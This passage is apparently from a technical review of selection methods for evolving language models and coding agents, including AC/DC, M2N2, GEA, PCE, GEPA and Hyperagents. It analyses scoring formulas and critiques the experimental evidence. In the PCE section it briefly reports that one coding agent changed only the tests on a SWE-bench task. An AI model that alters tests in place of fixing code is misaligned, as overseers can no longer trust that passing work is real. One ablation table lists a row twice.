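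With a symmetric distance, G would rank well above A, even though G solves only one task, which every model solves. G is far from the others only because it fails so many tasks that they solve. (The general formula would normally use Euclidean distance, the square root of the number of tasks on which two models differ, which puts the three models in the same order.)

This is a general feature of skill vectors. Suppose $i$ solves $u$ tasks that a fitter model $j$ fails, and $j$ solves $g$ more tasks than $i$ in total. Then $j$ must solve $u+g$ tasks that $i$ fails, and the two differ on

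$$d = u + (u+g) = 2u + g$$

tasks. A model can increase $d$ by solving something new, but also by getting worse and widening the gap $g$. Two robots can take different routes through a maze and be equally fit, so this problem need not arise there. The one-sided difference drops $g$ and keeps only $u$.

At equal weights, $u_{i,j}$ is the number of percentage points that $i$ would add to $j$'s Coverage if the two worked as a pair. For example, B would raise F's Coverage from 7 tasks to 11, a gain of 33.3 points.

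But because the score averages a model's gains over single models, a model can score above 0 without adding anything to the group. If G were replaced with H, a near-copy of B that solves the same tasks except B5, H would add nothing to a population that already contains B. Yet H solves three tasks that F fails, three that A fails and none that B fails, so its average over the three fitter models is 2 tasks out of 12, a score of 16.7. AC/DC would keep H ahead of A. In a larger population, H would score close to 0 only once three fitter models solved nearly everything it does.

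Exact copies score even higher. The published procedure compares a model only with strictly fitter ones, so B and a duplicate of B are not compared with each other. At equal weights, both would score 33.3, and two copies of the fittest model would both score 999. Ties are rare when fitness is a continuous quantity, such as a robot's speed, but they are likely to be fairly common with 250 pass-or-fail tasks. Difficulty weights only reduce the problem. Adding a copy of B to the population of A, B and F would make the biology tasks less rare and lower B's score from 57.1 to 42.1. The copy would also score 42.1, and both would still be far above A.

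AC/DC chooses the final task force by the Coverage of the group, which avoids this weakness. Once B is in the task force, neither H nor a copy of B can add to its Coverage. Redundant models can still occupy some of the 16 places during the search.

### What happens when the tasks change

Renewing the tasks changes every model's skill vector, even though the models stay the same. In one experiment, the renewal at generation 45 added 71 tasks. If the pool of 250 was full, more than a quarter of the entries in each vector changed at once.

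Suppose the scientist replaces P2 to P5, which physics models now solve easily, with harder tasks P7 to P10. F solves P7 and P8, A solves only P7, and B solves none of them.

| Model | Solved before | Solved after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 | 4.2 |
| B | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 33.3 | 999 |
| F | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 999 | 25.0 |

For simplicity, the scores use equal weights and B6 stays in the pool. B is now the fittest model, and F keeps its place because it solves P6, P7 and P8, which B fails. AC/DC needs no new settings for this because it only compares the current models on the current tasks.

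A grid with fixed cells would work less well when the tasks change. A's accuracy has fallen from 50% to 25%, so it would move to a different bin even though the model is the same. CycleQD sets the limits of its bins from the starting experts' scores, and those limits would soon be out of date if the tasks kept getting harder. A designer could retest all the models and rebuild the grid with new limits each time the tasks are renewed. But two models that had separate cells might then share one, and the search would lose one of them because the boundaries had moved. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested a related case, in which a maze robot's descriptors came from a neural network that kept learning during the search. They could not use MAP-Elites, and Dominated Novelty Search did better than the other methods that do not use fixed cells.

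Skill vectors can be compared only if they all refer to the same tasks. If F kept its old vector and a new offspring had one from the new pool, the second entry would refer to P2 for F and perhaps P7 for the offspring, so the one-sided difference between them would be meaningless. AC/DC therefore tests the active models on the new tasks after each renewal, before comparing them again. With 71 new tasks and 16 models, this requires 1,136 answers, compared with 2,000 for the eight offspring of an ordinary generation.

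The historical archive needs a much larger update because it contains models from different stages of the run, whose last vectors refer to different pools. The instructions for the released code, Sakana AI's *AC/DC*, include a separate step that tests the archived models on the global pool before any benchmark evaluation. Testing about 80 models on 1,000 tasks takes some 80,000 answers, compared with the 100,000 that the offspring produce during the whole search. The example command also allows 1,024 tokens for each answer, twice the limit during the search, so a model that writes long answers could solve more tasks in this final test than in the one that got it into the archive.

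### Sharing credit for each task: M2N2

AC/DC's weighting resembles an earlier idea from the same company. M2N2, short for Model Merging of Natural Niches, is the method in which Abrantes and colleagues make models compete for individual data points. It has no behaviour descriptor and no measure of distance. On pass-or-fail data, each data point is worth one unit of credit, and the models that get it right share that unit equally. If $z_q$ models solve task $q$, model $i$ receives

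$$\sum_q \frac{s_{i,q}}{z_q}$$

(The original formula adds a tiny number to $z_q$ to avoid dividing by zero.) A new model enters the archive if it does better than the worst model in it.

In a population of A, B, F and G on the original twelve tasks, B receives 4.58 units of credit, F 3.58, A 2.58 and G 0.25. B receives more than F, even though F solves more tasks, because there are four tasks that only B solves. The credits add up to 11, the number of tasks that at least one model solves. Adding a model therefore raises the total only if it solves a task that no other model solves, and any credit it receives for other tasks is taken from the models that already solve them.

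M2N2 treats duplicates more strictly than AC/DC does. A copy of B would cut B's credit from 4.58 to 2.45, level with A. M2N2 also distinguishes A from G, which both score 0 in AC/DC because they solve nothing that F fails. But AC/DC more strongly protects a specialist with one or two unique successes. In M2N2, a broadly capable model can displace that specialist by collecting a lot of credit from tasks that many others solve.

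M2N2, by Abrantes and colleagues, also uses a one-sided difference, but to choose parents. It picks the first parent by its credit. The second parent is more likely to be a model that succeeds where the first fails, with extra weight for tasks that few models solve. If F is the first parent, B has an attraction score of 4 and A has 0. AC/DC pairs its parents at random and applies the difference only when deciding which models survive. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their score is related to the one in M2N2.

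Abrantes and colleagues also compared M2N2 with a baseline that binned models by accuracy. In their first experiment, they evolved small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The baseline, MAP-Elites, placed networks in a 10 by 10 grid by their accuracy on odd digits and on even digits. It kept networks that were bad at both because the grid had cells for them, so a low score counted as a form of diversity, as it can in CycleQD. MAP-Elites ended with lower Coverage of the training data than M2N2.

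The second experiment merged two 7-billion-parameter language models, one good at mathematics and the other at online shopping tasks. Over three runs, the final model from M2N2 averaged 63.5% on the two benchmarks. MAP-Elites with a 4 by 4 grid of accuracies averaged 60.1%, the same as a plain genetic algorithm with no mechanism for preserving diversity. Choosing partners by attraction made little difference, since M2N2 reached 63.0% without it.

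These results count against accuracy bins, but the test was less favourable to them than CycleQD's design is. The axes of Abrantes and colleagues' grids were the same accuracies that the search was trying to raise, so models in the same cell had similar overall scores, and competition between them could achieve little. In each of CycleQD's archives, the models in a cell compete on a third benchmark that is not one of the axes, so their scores can differ widely.

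## Does selection on skill vectors give broader populations?

Eight models from AC/DC cover 69.0% of benchmark tasks between them, compared with 65.4% for eight from CycleQD. Only part of that gap can come from the descriptor, because the two systems also used different tasks during the search and different rules for choosing the final models. In the comparison that comes closest to isolating the descriptor's effect, the gap is about one percentage point.

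### Three methods at equal N

Dai and colleagues compared AC/DC with two methods whose tasks stay fixed: CycleQD and a plain version of Dominated Novelty Search. All three methods merged 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2 family. The two baselines used the same 200 training tasks, 50 each from GSM8K, MBPP and AgentBench's database and operating-system benchmarks. AC/DC used its own synthetic tasks.

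The final test measured Coverage on eight benchmarks. Four of them (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems) are normally multiple-choice, so a group of models could cover a question by guessing different options. Dai and colleagues therefore removed the options, dropped the questions that make no sense without them, and had a judge model compare each free-text answer with the correct one.

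| Method | N=3, without Minerva | N=3, all eight | N=8, without Minerva | N=8, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC/DC | 60.82 | 58.21 | 69.00 | 66.86 |
| Dominated Novelty Search | 60.18 | 58.39 | 66.48 | 64.97 |
| CycleQD | 59.85 | 58.13 | 65.42 | 63.68 |

Dai and colleagues leave Minerva, a set of competition mathematics problems, out of their main comparison because limited computing power forced them to cap answers at a short length, which lowers scores. However, the cap applied to all three methods, and leaving Minerva out helps AC/DC. At N=3, AC/DC covered 39.9% of Minerva, while the other two methods covered about 46%. With Minerva included, the three methods are within 0.3 points of one another, and Dominated Novelty Search is slightly ahead.

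At N=8, AC/DC leads with or without Minerva. It even leads on GSM8K and MBPP, from which the baselines took half of their training tasks. At N=3, both baselines beat it on those two benchmarks. (AC/DC did have some contact with GSM8K, because one of its hand-picked seed tasks is a GSM8K training problem.)

The methods differ in several ways at once:

| | AC/DC | Dominated Novelty Search | CycleQD |
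|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks during the search | About 1,000 synthetic tasks, renewed regularly | 200 fixed tasks | The same 200 tasks |
| Descriptor | Skill vector | Skill vector | Binned accuracy on whole benchmarks |
| Competition | With fitter models, no cells | With fitter models, no cells | Within cells, in four archives |
| Choice of the final eight | Highest joint Coverage of the synthetic tasks | Highest competition scores | Best two from each archive |

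Dai and colleagues do not specify the descriptor for the Dominated Novelty Search baseline, but it is presumably a skill vector with 200 entries. If so, this baseline and AC/DC both use skill vectors, and the 2.5-point gap between them at N=8 is not evidence for or against skill vectors. AC/DC and CycleQD differ in every row, so the gap between them could have several causes. Dominated Novelty Search and CycleQD are the only pair that use the same tasks but different descriptors.

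### The closest test of the descriptor

Dai and colleagues first compared these two methods on the 200 training tasks. The top five models from Dominated Novelty Search covered 60.5% of the tasks, and five from CycleQD covered 56.5%, a difference of 8 tasks. With twenty models each, the figures were 70% and 65%, a difference of 10 tasks.

This lead did not clearly carry over to new questions of the same kind. At N=8, CycleQD was ahead by 0.7 points on the GSM8K test set, and Dominated Novelty Search was ahead by 1.0 point on MBPP. More than half of the overall lead of 1.06 points came from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, general-knowledge tests on which neither method had trained. The lead on HumanEval was only two of 164 programming problems.

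The rule for choosing the final models could explain much of the difference. Dai and colleagues took the models from CycleQD's archives that scored highest on each training benchmark. They took the models from the other method that had the highest competition scores, which reward a model for differing from fitter ones. Only the second rule favours models that complement one another, so it would probably have picked a broader group even if both searches had found equally varied models.

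The bins in this experiment may also not have been coarse. With 50 training tasks per benchmark, scores move in steps of 2 points. The coding bins in the original CycleQD experiment were about 1.7 points wide, so bins of that width would hold at most one possible score each. Dai and colleagues do not report the widths they used. If their bins were this narrow, two models would have competed only when they tied on all three of an archive's descriptor benchmarks. Such ties would be rare, so most models would have kept a place in an archive, and the final choice would have mattered even more.

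A cleaner experiment, which Dai and colleagues did not try, would run Dominated Novelty Search twice on the same 200 tasks. One run would describe each model by its 200 results and the other by its four benchmark accuracies. The algorithm accepts either list. The same rule, such as highest joint Coverage, would then choose the final models from both runs.

### How much the final choice matters

They did test the final choice separately, by comparing three rules for picking models from the same archives. The first rule took the group with the highest joint Coverage of the synthetic tasks, the second took the fittest models, and the third picked at random. The results are averages over four model families and seven benchmarks, excluding Minerva.

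| Rule | N=3 | N=8 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest joint Coverage | 60.47 | 68.24 |
| Highest fitness | 59.94 | 67.44 |
| Random | 57.38 | 65.74 |

This experiment does isolate the value of keeping results unaveraged, but only for the last step. Choosing by fitness uses the average of each skill vector, while choosing by Coverage uses the separate entries. At N=8, choosing by fitness gained 1.7 points over a random choice, and choosing by Coverage gained another 0.8. At N=3, the gains were 2.6 and 0.5 points. Using the separate entries therefore helped, but in both cases it added less than using the average did.

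The advantage over selection on fitness might be larger with a different archive. All these models came from searches that had already selected on skill vectors, so the fittest eight were probably more varied than the fittest eight from an ordinary search.

Changing only the final rule moved Coverage at N=8 by between 0.8 and 2.5 points. Dominated Novelty Search and CycleQD use different final rules, so the 1.06-point gap between them is weak evidence about their descriptors.

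In the Qwen2 run, the Coverage rule selected eight models that had each solved between 53% and 62% of the synthetic tasks, so it included some fairly weak models for what they added to the group. One of the eight was the general assistant from which the run had started, with its weights unchanged.

### Selection on fitness alone

AC/DC's ablation shows the effect of ignoring diversity during the search. Dai and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time, again with Qwen2 and without Minerva.

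| Version | N=3 | N=8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AC/DC | 60.82 | 69.00 |
| Selection on fitness only | 58.36 | 67.82 |
| No gibberish filter | 58.43 | 68.12 |
| No novelty filter for tasks | 60.32 | 68.63 |
| No gibberish filter | 58.43 | 68.12 |
| Without all four parts | 58.46 | 61.98 |

Replacing the competition score with plain fitness lowered the result by 2.5 points at N=3 and 1.2 at N=8. This is evidence that selecting for diversity helps. But the fitness-only version has no diversity mechanism, so the comparison can't show whether selecting for diverse skill vectors works better than selecting for diverse benchmark scores. An ablation with binned accuracies in place of skill vectors would have tested that.

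The larger loss at N=3 is unexpected, since redundant models would seem to matter more in a bigger group. Perhaps with eight places the final Coverage rule can make up for a less varied archive. Removing all four parts also gave odd results. At N=3 the loss was slightly smaller than from removing only the gibberish filter, but at N=8 it was 7.0 points, about twice the sum of the four separate losses. Dai and colleagues take the large loss at N=8 as a sign that the parts reinforce one another. Chance differences between runs could also explain some of these results.

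Diversity selection can preserve a lower-scoring model long enough for it to have offspring. For example, one final model, from generation 17, descended from a generation 14 model that solved 47.6% of its tasks, less than either of its parents (52.8% and 48.8%). Selection on fitness could have eliminated that ancestor before it reproduced.

Some systems deliberately select on fitness. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use a method called GENOME to evolve adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for a shared base model. GENOME always keeps the fittest adapters and fills the remaining places at random, with better odds for fitter candidates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that merging in proportion to fitness "tends to contract diversity over generations", and use random mutation to counteract this. A variant that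 combines the answers of the fittest models beat Model Swarms, an earlier method for adapting a group of models, by an average of 10.75% in relative terms.

GENOME's success is compatible with the AC/DC ablation because the two systems have different objectives. GENOME optimises the average fitness of its best $k$ models. By that measure, $k$ copies of one excellent model would be ideal, but their Coverage would be no higher than that of a single copy.

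### Fixed and evolving tasks

The gap between AC/DC and the Dominated Novelty Search baseline might come from AC/DC's evolving tasks. Dai and colleagues compared evolving and fixed tasks on Qwen2.5 and report Coverage of 67.93% and 64.31%, respectively, at N=8. At N=3, the figures were almost equal, at 60.27% and 60.16%. These averages include Minerva but not MBPP.

Dai and colleagues took the fixed-task figure from the task force at generation 5 of an ordinary AC/DC run, before the tasks had changed, rather than from a full search on fixed tasks. The comparison is therefore also between 5 generations and 50, or about 40 offspring and 400. Any search that was still improving would do better with ten times as many candidates, even if its tasks never changed.

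Dai and colleagues argue that a search on fixed tasks would have stalled at around that level. They point to the Dominated Novelty Search baseline, in which the number of new models entering the population fell early, while AC/DC kept adding them. This is a reasonable guess, but the baseline used different tasks and a different model family, and Coverage can keep rising even when few new models enter. Running the search for all 50 generations on the initial tasks would show whether it stalls.

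### Variation between runs

An evolutionary search involves many random choices, so a second run with the same settings produces different models. Dai and colleagues report repeat runs of AC/DC only for Qwen2.5, and only two of them. The standard deviation averaged 0.64 points per benchmark at N=3 and 1.80 at N=8. The two runs differed by about 2 points on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro at N=8, and by 7 points on Minerva.

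Dominated Novelty Search scored 2.2 points higher than CycleQD on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Two identical AC/DC runs on another model family differed by about as much. Two runs are too few to estimate the variation well, and averaging over benchmarks should reduce it, but a one-point gap between single runs could easily be due to chance.

Modest changes to the set-up had effects of a similar size. Leaving a coding problem out of the four seed tasks raised Coverage on Qwen2.5 from 67.93% to 69.31% at N=8. This version's scores match AC/DC's headline results for Qwen2.5 on almost every benchmark, so those results appear to come from the more successful set-up. In a Qwen2 run, a different scientist model wrote 555 tasks instead of about 1,000, and Coverage of all eight benchmarks fell from 66.86% to 65.46%, still slightly above both baselines.

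The significance tests estimate whether the same groups of models would probably keep their ranking on other benchmarks of this kind, but not whether new runs would produce the same ranking. For each benchmark, Dai and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 1, and calculated the difference between two methods. They then resampled these differences with replacement 50,000 times and averaged each sample. The p-value is the share of samples in which the supposedly better method did not have the higher average score.

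| Comparison, without Minerva | p at N=3 | p at N=8 |
|---|---|---|
| AC/DC over CycleQD | 0.036 | below 0.0001 |
| AC/DC over Dominated Novelty Search | 0.043 | below 0.0001 |
| Dominated Novelty Search over CycleQD | 0.107 | 0.013 |

The two smallest p-values are weaker evidence than they look. AC/DC beat both rivals on all seven benchmarks at N=8, so no sample of the seven differences could have a negative average. The p-value would have been just as low if every lead had been a hundredth of a point. A sign test, which counts only wins and losses, gives 1/128, or 0.008, for seven wins out of seven. For Dominated Novelty Search, which beat CycleQD on six of the seven, it gives 0.06.

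Dai and colleagues also report that AC/DC's Qwen3 models beat repeated answers from a single model on three knowledge benchmarks, but whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the test. The p-value is below 0.0001 with the sampling method and 0.16 with a standard paired t-test.

No independent replication seems to have appeared yet. Sakana AI's released code would help with one, since it includes the search, the scripts that calculate Coverage, and two tools for viewing how the models and tasks evolved. Its instructions cover AC/DC and the repeated-answer baseline but not the CycleQD runs, so anyone repeating the comparison of descriptors would have to reconstruct those runs.

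### Profiles by subject

Coverage measures how much a group solves together, but not which members solve what. Dai and colleagues show this with a chart of each task-force model's accuracy by MMLU-Pro subject. One model leads in biology, and another does better in business and computer science. A third, Model 4, is not the most accurate overall but answers some chemistry questions that no other model in the group can. On the project page, they describe the task force as having "more complementary experts" than a control group, whose profiles are nearly flat.

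The control group consists of eight sets of answers from one model, which differ only through random sampling. A single model has one underlying level of skill in each subject, so the eight profiles should look alike. The contrast confirms that the AC/DC models differ from one another by more than sampling noise, but eight merged models from almost any method might do the same. Profiles of eight models from CycleQD or the fitness-only ablation would be a better comparison.

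The chart plots averages, so it also cannot show whether models complement one another within a subject. The observation about Model 4 depends on results for individual questions, and Dai and colleagues do not say how many questions it involves.

The number matters because some unique successes will occur even without specialisation. Suppose eight equally good models each have an independent 5% chance of solving any of 100 hard questions. The expected number of questions that exactly one model solves is

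$$100 \times 8 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^7 \approx 28$$

or three or four for each model. Every one of them could then appear to have its own speciality. To show that Model 4 has a real advantage in chemistry, one could identify the questions that it alone solves and test all eight models on new questions of the same type.

### The failure with Llama 3

Selection can only keep models that merging produces, and merging produced little of value with Llama 3. Dai and colleagues started from the same three kinds of seed model as with Qwen2.5, this time with 8 billion parameters each. At N=3, the final task force covered 53.2% of the eight benchmarks, less than the 54.4% that the three seed models covered without evolution. The loss was largest in mathematics, where Coverage fell from 94.5% to 87.3% on GSM8K and from 47.9% to 37.8% on Minerva.

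The gibberish filter rejected many more models in this run than in the Qwen2 run. Dai and colleagues recommend watching for this in the first few generations as a sign that a run will fail. They attribute the failure to seeds that merge badly, and tried to predict it from the distances between the seeds' weights. For each set of three seeds, they divided the smallest distance between any two by the largest.

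| Seeds | Smallest distance ÷ largest | How well they merged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.047 | Well |
| Qwen2.5, the set in the main experiments | 0.097 | Well |
| DeepSeek | 0.642 | Best of all |
| Llama 3 | 0.786 | Poorly |
| Qwen2.5, official specialists | 0.834 | Poorly |

A low ratio means that two of the seeds are much closer to each other than to the third. Dai and colleagues count the ratio's prediction as correct in four of five cases, all except DeepSeek. They found the pattern in those same five cases, so it still needs testing on new ones. The two Qwen2.5 sets show that the choice of fine-tuned models can matter more than the base model. CycleQD's results also suggest this, because Kuroki and colleagues successfully merged three experts that they had fine-tuned themselves from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

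Dai and colleagues did not run CycleQD on these seeds, so the failure is not evidence for bins. But it limits their other results. For example, the averages for the three task-force rules come only from the four model families on which merging worked.

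## Choosing which coding agents to improve: Group-Evolving Agents and related systems

AC/DC picks parents at random and uses skill vectors to decide which models survive. Systems that evolve coding agents often keep almost every working agent in an archive instead, and use test results to decide which ones to improve next.

A coding agent is a language model plus a program, often called a harness, that gives the model instructions and tools and controls how it works through a task. In these systems the model's weights stay fixed. An agent examines its own code and the logs of a failed task, then rewrites part of the code to produce a new agent. Group-Evolving Agents (GEA), Weng and colleagues' system, selects parents, the agents from which new ones are produced, partly by how unusual their skill vectors are.

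### How GEA scores a possible parent

GEA tests every agent on a fixed set of probe tasks. If $z_i$ is agent $i$'s skill vector, the distance between two agents is the cosine distance

$$d(i,j) = 1-\frac{z_i^{\top}z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert} = 1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{ab}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of tasks that the two agents solve and $c$ is the number that both solve. (The original formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The distance is 0 for identical records and 1 for agents with no solved task in common. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents nearest to it, and its score is

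$$\text{score}(i) = \alpha_i\sqrt{\text{nov}(i)}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its performance. The two agents with the highest scores become the parents.

Five models from the twelve-task example show how this works. A and C are mainly physics specialists, B is a biology specialist, F solves all the physics and one biology task, and G solves only P1. With five models, each has exactly four neighbours.

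| Model | Tasks solved | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| F | 7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| C | 6 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| A | 6 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| G | 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

GEA would choose B and F, which together solve 11 of the 12 tasks. Cosine distance makes the weak model G look novel, whereas AC/DC's one-sided score would not. G still ranks last after GEA multiplies by performance.

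Weng and colleagues describe novelty as "a mild bias" alongside performance. Because the score uses the square root of novelty, an agent with half the performance of another needs four times its novelty to get the same score. This is difficult when novelty varies little, but much easier when the best agents resemble one another. Suppose five agents each solve 59 of 60 tasks and each misses a different one. The distance between any two is 1 − 58/59, or 0.017, so each scores 0.13. A weaker agent solves 42 tasks, and each of its four nearest neighbours solves those 42 and 17 more. Its novelty is 0.16 and its score is 0.28. GEA would rank this agent above the other five as a parent, even though it solves nothing that the others miss.

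### Ten probe tasks

Testing agents is expensive. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) calls the usual approach "evaluate-and-select" and notes that testing $M$ candidates on $N$ tasks takes $MN$ runs. Weng and colleagues estimate that a full GEA search costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix problems in real software projects, and $1,500 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the more expensive of the two models the agents used. At that rate, testing an agent on all 500 tasks would cost about $3,100.

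GEA therefore tests agents in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, a new agent first tries 10 tasks. If it solves any, it moves on to a 50-task subset with a similar range of difficulty to the full benchmark. Only the two best agents take the full test. On Polyglot, the search uses 10 tasks, and agents that solve more than 40% of them take a separate test of 50. Weng and colleagues don't state the length of the skill vectors, but these stages imply about 50 entries for SWE-bench and 10 for Polyglot.

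A vector of ten entries has only 1,024 possible values, and 56 of them correspond to solving at least eight tasks. Each additional success raises an agent's performance by ten percentage points. The ten tasks cover six languages, an average of fewer than two per language, so the vector can hardly distinguish an agent that is bad at Rust from one that failed a single Rust exercise.

GEA can also reject its best agents when they tie. If five agents solve all ten tasks, each has four neighbours with an identical record, so all five have zero novelty and therefore a score of zero. GEA would then select weaker agents instead. Any five agents with identical records would also score zero, but such ties are much less likely with 50 tasks than with 10.

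### What GEA's results compare

GEA's best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 88.3% of Polyglot tasks. Weng and colleagues' own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), an earlier system that improves one parent at a time, reached 56.7% and 68.3%. Both systems used the same language models and produced the same number of agents, 60 on SWE-bench and 40 on Polyglot.

The SWE-bench figures may not come from the same tasks. A score of 71.0% is 355 out of 500, but no whole number of tasks out of 500 gives 56.7%. That score matches 34 out of 60, and the two smaller sets have 60 tasks combined. A score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger than 14.3 points.

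Besides choosing parents differently from DGM, GEA has its two parents share their experience. Each receives the other's past code changes and the log of a task that the other failed, whereas a parent in DGM receives only its own history. No experiment removes the novelty term while keeping this sharing, so the results don't show whether choosing parents by skill vector helps. A simple test would be to run GEA with the two best-performing agents as parents in every generation.

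Weng and colleagues' other analyses mostly concern sharing. In one, they inserted bugs into an agent's code and paired it with a working agent. GEA repaired the bugs in 1.4 generations on average, against 5 for an agent working alone. They chose the pairs themselves, so the novelty score was not used. They also found that GEA's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for DGM's. But an agent that learns from two parents' histories will tend to have more ancestors however the system picks those parents.

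### Comparing every agent on one task

In a table of results with a row for each agent and a column for each task, GEA compares rows. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduced Population-Centered Evolution (PCE), which also compares results within a column. For a task that a parent has attempted, PCE compares the results of all agents in the population, including those that are not parents.

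For example, records were available for 17 agents on one SWE-bench task. Six had solved it, ten had submitted an empty patch (one with no code changes), and one had changed only the tests. A language model compared the logs and found that giving agents more retries had not reliably prevented empty patches. This led PCE to examine the code that ends an attempt. That code did not check whether a patch existed, but the new agent's version did.

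Yan and colleagues compared PCE with GEA using the same models, starting code and rule for choosing parents. Each run produced about 20 new agents. The table gives averages over two runs on SWE-bench and three on Polyglot, for the 60 tasks that guided each search.

| Benchmark | System | Best agent | Coverage by all new agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GEA | 70.0% | 84.2% | 14.2 points |
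| SWE-bench Verified | PCE | 75.0% | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| Polyglot | GEA | 85.6% | 100% | 14.4 points |
| Polyglot | PCE | 99.4% | 100% | 0.6 points |

PCE hardly changed what the population could solve collectively, but its best agent solved more of those tasks. On tasks not used in the search, PCE's agent solved 102 of 140 from SWE-bench and 160 of 165 from Polyglot, while GEA's solved 98 and 149.

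Yan and colleagues attribute the gap to successes that are spread across the population and not combined in any single agent, but some of it is probably luck. When they ran GEA's best Polyglot agent five times on the same 60 tasks, it solved 92% of them on average and every task at least once. Repeated attempts by one agent can therefore reach the same Coverage as a whole population.

In further Polyglot runs, Yan and colleagues varied the evidence that PCE receives. When PCE received only the counts of each outcome on the chosen task, its best agent solved 59 of 60 tasks. When it received a separate summary of every agent's attempt, with no comparison between them, its best agent solved 56, close to the 54 of the main GEA run. Comparing the records seems to matter more than having more of them, though they ran each variant only once.

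Both systems choose parents by GEA's rule, so this comparison doesn't test the rule, but it shows how the rule behaves. In the main GEA run on Polyglot, one early agent was a parent of 14 of the 16 later children. In one PCE run, an agent that solved 42 of 60 tasks was a parent of all 16, while many of its descendants solved more than 55. The rule probably kept choosing these agents because agents that solve nearly every task have little novelty when it is measured by cosine distance.

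Preferring a middling parent did no obvious harm in that run, since four of its children solved 59 tasks. In PCE's three runs, the largest single improvements added 17, 19 and 18 tasks, all from parents below the population's median. Yan and colleagues conclude that PCE doesn't need a diverse population or an agent with a rare skill. The rule may still matter because it picks agents with room to improve, but neither system's experiments test this.

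### Best on individual tasks: GEPA

Per-task records can guide the choice of parents without any measure of distance. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, presented as a way to improve the prompts of AI systems, favours candidates that do best on particular tasks. It chooses a parent in four steps:

1. For each task in a validation set, it finds the candidates with the best score so far, including ties.
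2. It collects every candidate that is best on at least one task.
3. It removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.
4. It draws one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best.

In the twelve-task example, F dominates A and G because it solves everything they solve and more, which leaves B, C and F. F is best or joint best on 8 tasks, and B and C on 7 each, so F has a 36% chance of being chosen and B and C have 32% each. (All three count as joint best on B6, which no agent solves.) B and F together solve everything C solves, but neither does alone, so C remains a candidate, with the same chance as B.

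Agrawal and colleagues use this rule because always improving the candidate with the best average can trap the search at a local optimum, where small changes no longer help. Under the rule, a candidate with a poor average can become a parent if it solves one hard task. GEPA still returns the candidate with the best average at the end.

If one candidate solves every task, GEPA will always choose it or another with a perfect record, because a perfect record dominates all weaker ones. GEA may rank a weaker agent above it if that agent's record is more unusual. GEPA's rule distinguishes less between candidates on very hard tasks, because a task that every candidate fails counts as a tie and adds equally to each one's chance of being chosen.

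GEPA beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average across six benchmarks while using up to 35 times fewer runs. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule, because GEPA also has a language model read the logs of each attempt and suggest better prompts. *SpecForge* (2026) uses a similar rule for coding agents, with a pass rate for each component of a program instead of a score for each task. It keeps only states of the program that no other state dominates, because a change that helps one component may damage another. It also rejects a new state whose pass rates equal those of an existing one, which prevents duplicates from filling the archive.

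### Counting offspring: Hyperagents

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, extended DGM so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure by which it improves itself. Their rule for choosing parents has a "novelty bonus", but it ignores which tasks an agent solves. An agent with performance $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\times\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

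where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average performance of the three best agents. The system draws parents with probability proportional to this weight.

Suppose the three best agents average 60%. An agent at 60% with no children has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four children. An agent at 40% with no children has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent than the 60% agent with four children. Two agents with identical skill vectors both get the full bonus if neither has children. An agent that solves tasks no other agent can solve loses most of its bonus after a few attempts to improve the agent.

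Counting children needs no extra tests, and it works even when performance is not pass or fail, as in the robotics experiments in *Hyperagents*. Unlike GEA's rule, it also directly limits how often the search returns to one parent. But it can spread effort across many agents that all have the same weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing parents, with five runs of each, on predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for a simulated robot. Random choice gave an average score of 0.428. Starting with random choice and letting the agents rewrite the rule gave 0.491, and the rule above gave 0.532. The differences were not statistically significant. The rules the agents wrote usually favoured agents that performed well and had few children, and some later versions added a bonus for diversity. None of the three methods used a fixed rule based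 on skill vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a rule would have done better.

### Which parents improve most?

A good parent is an agent whose offspring improve, and test scores might not identify such agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beneath the Surface* by applying several selection rules to the same parents. They used two benchmarks, a set of banking customer-service tasks and Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks in a computer terminal), each with two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex, for four combinations in total.

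For each combination, Wang and colleagues formed a pool of four parents, one from each of four evolutionary methods. Every parent produced three offspring through the same procedure, so differences in how the original methods rewrote code could not affect the result. They then tested every parent and offspring eight times on tasks not used in the search. The best parent in a pool was the one whose offspring improved on it the most on average.

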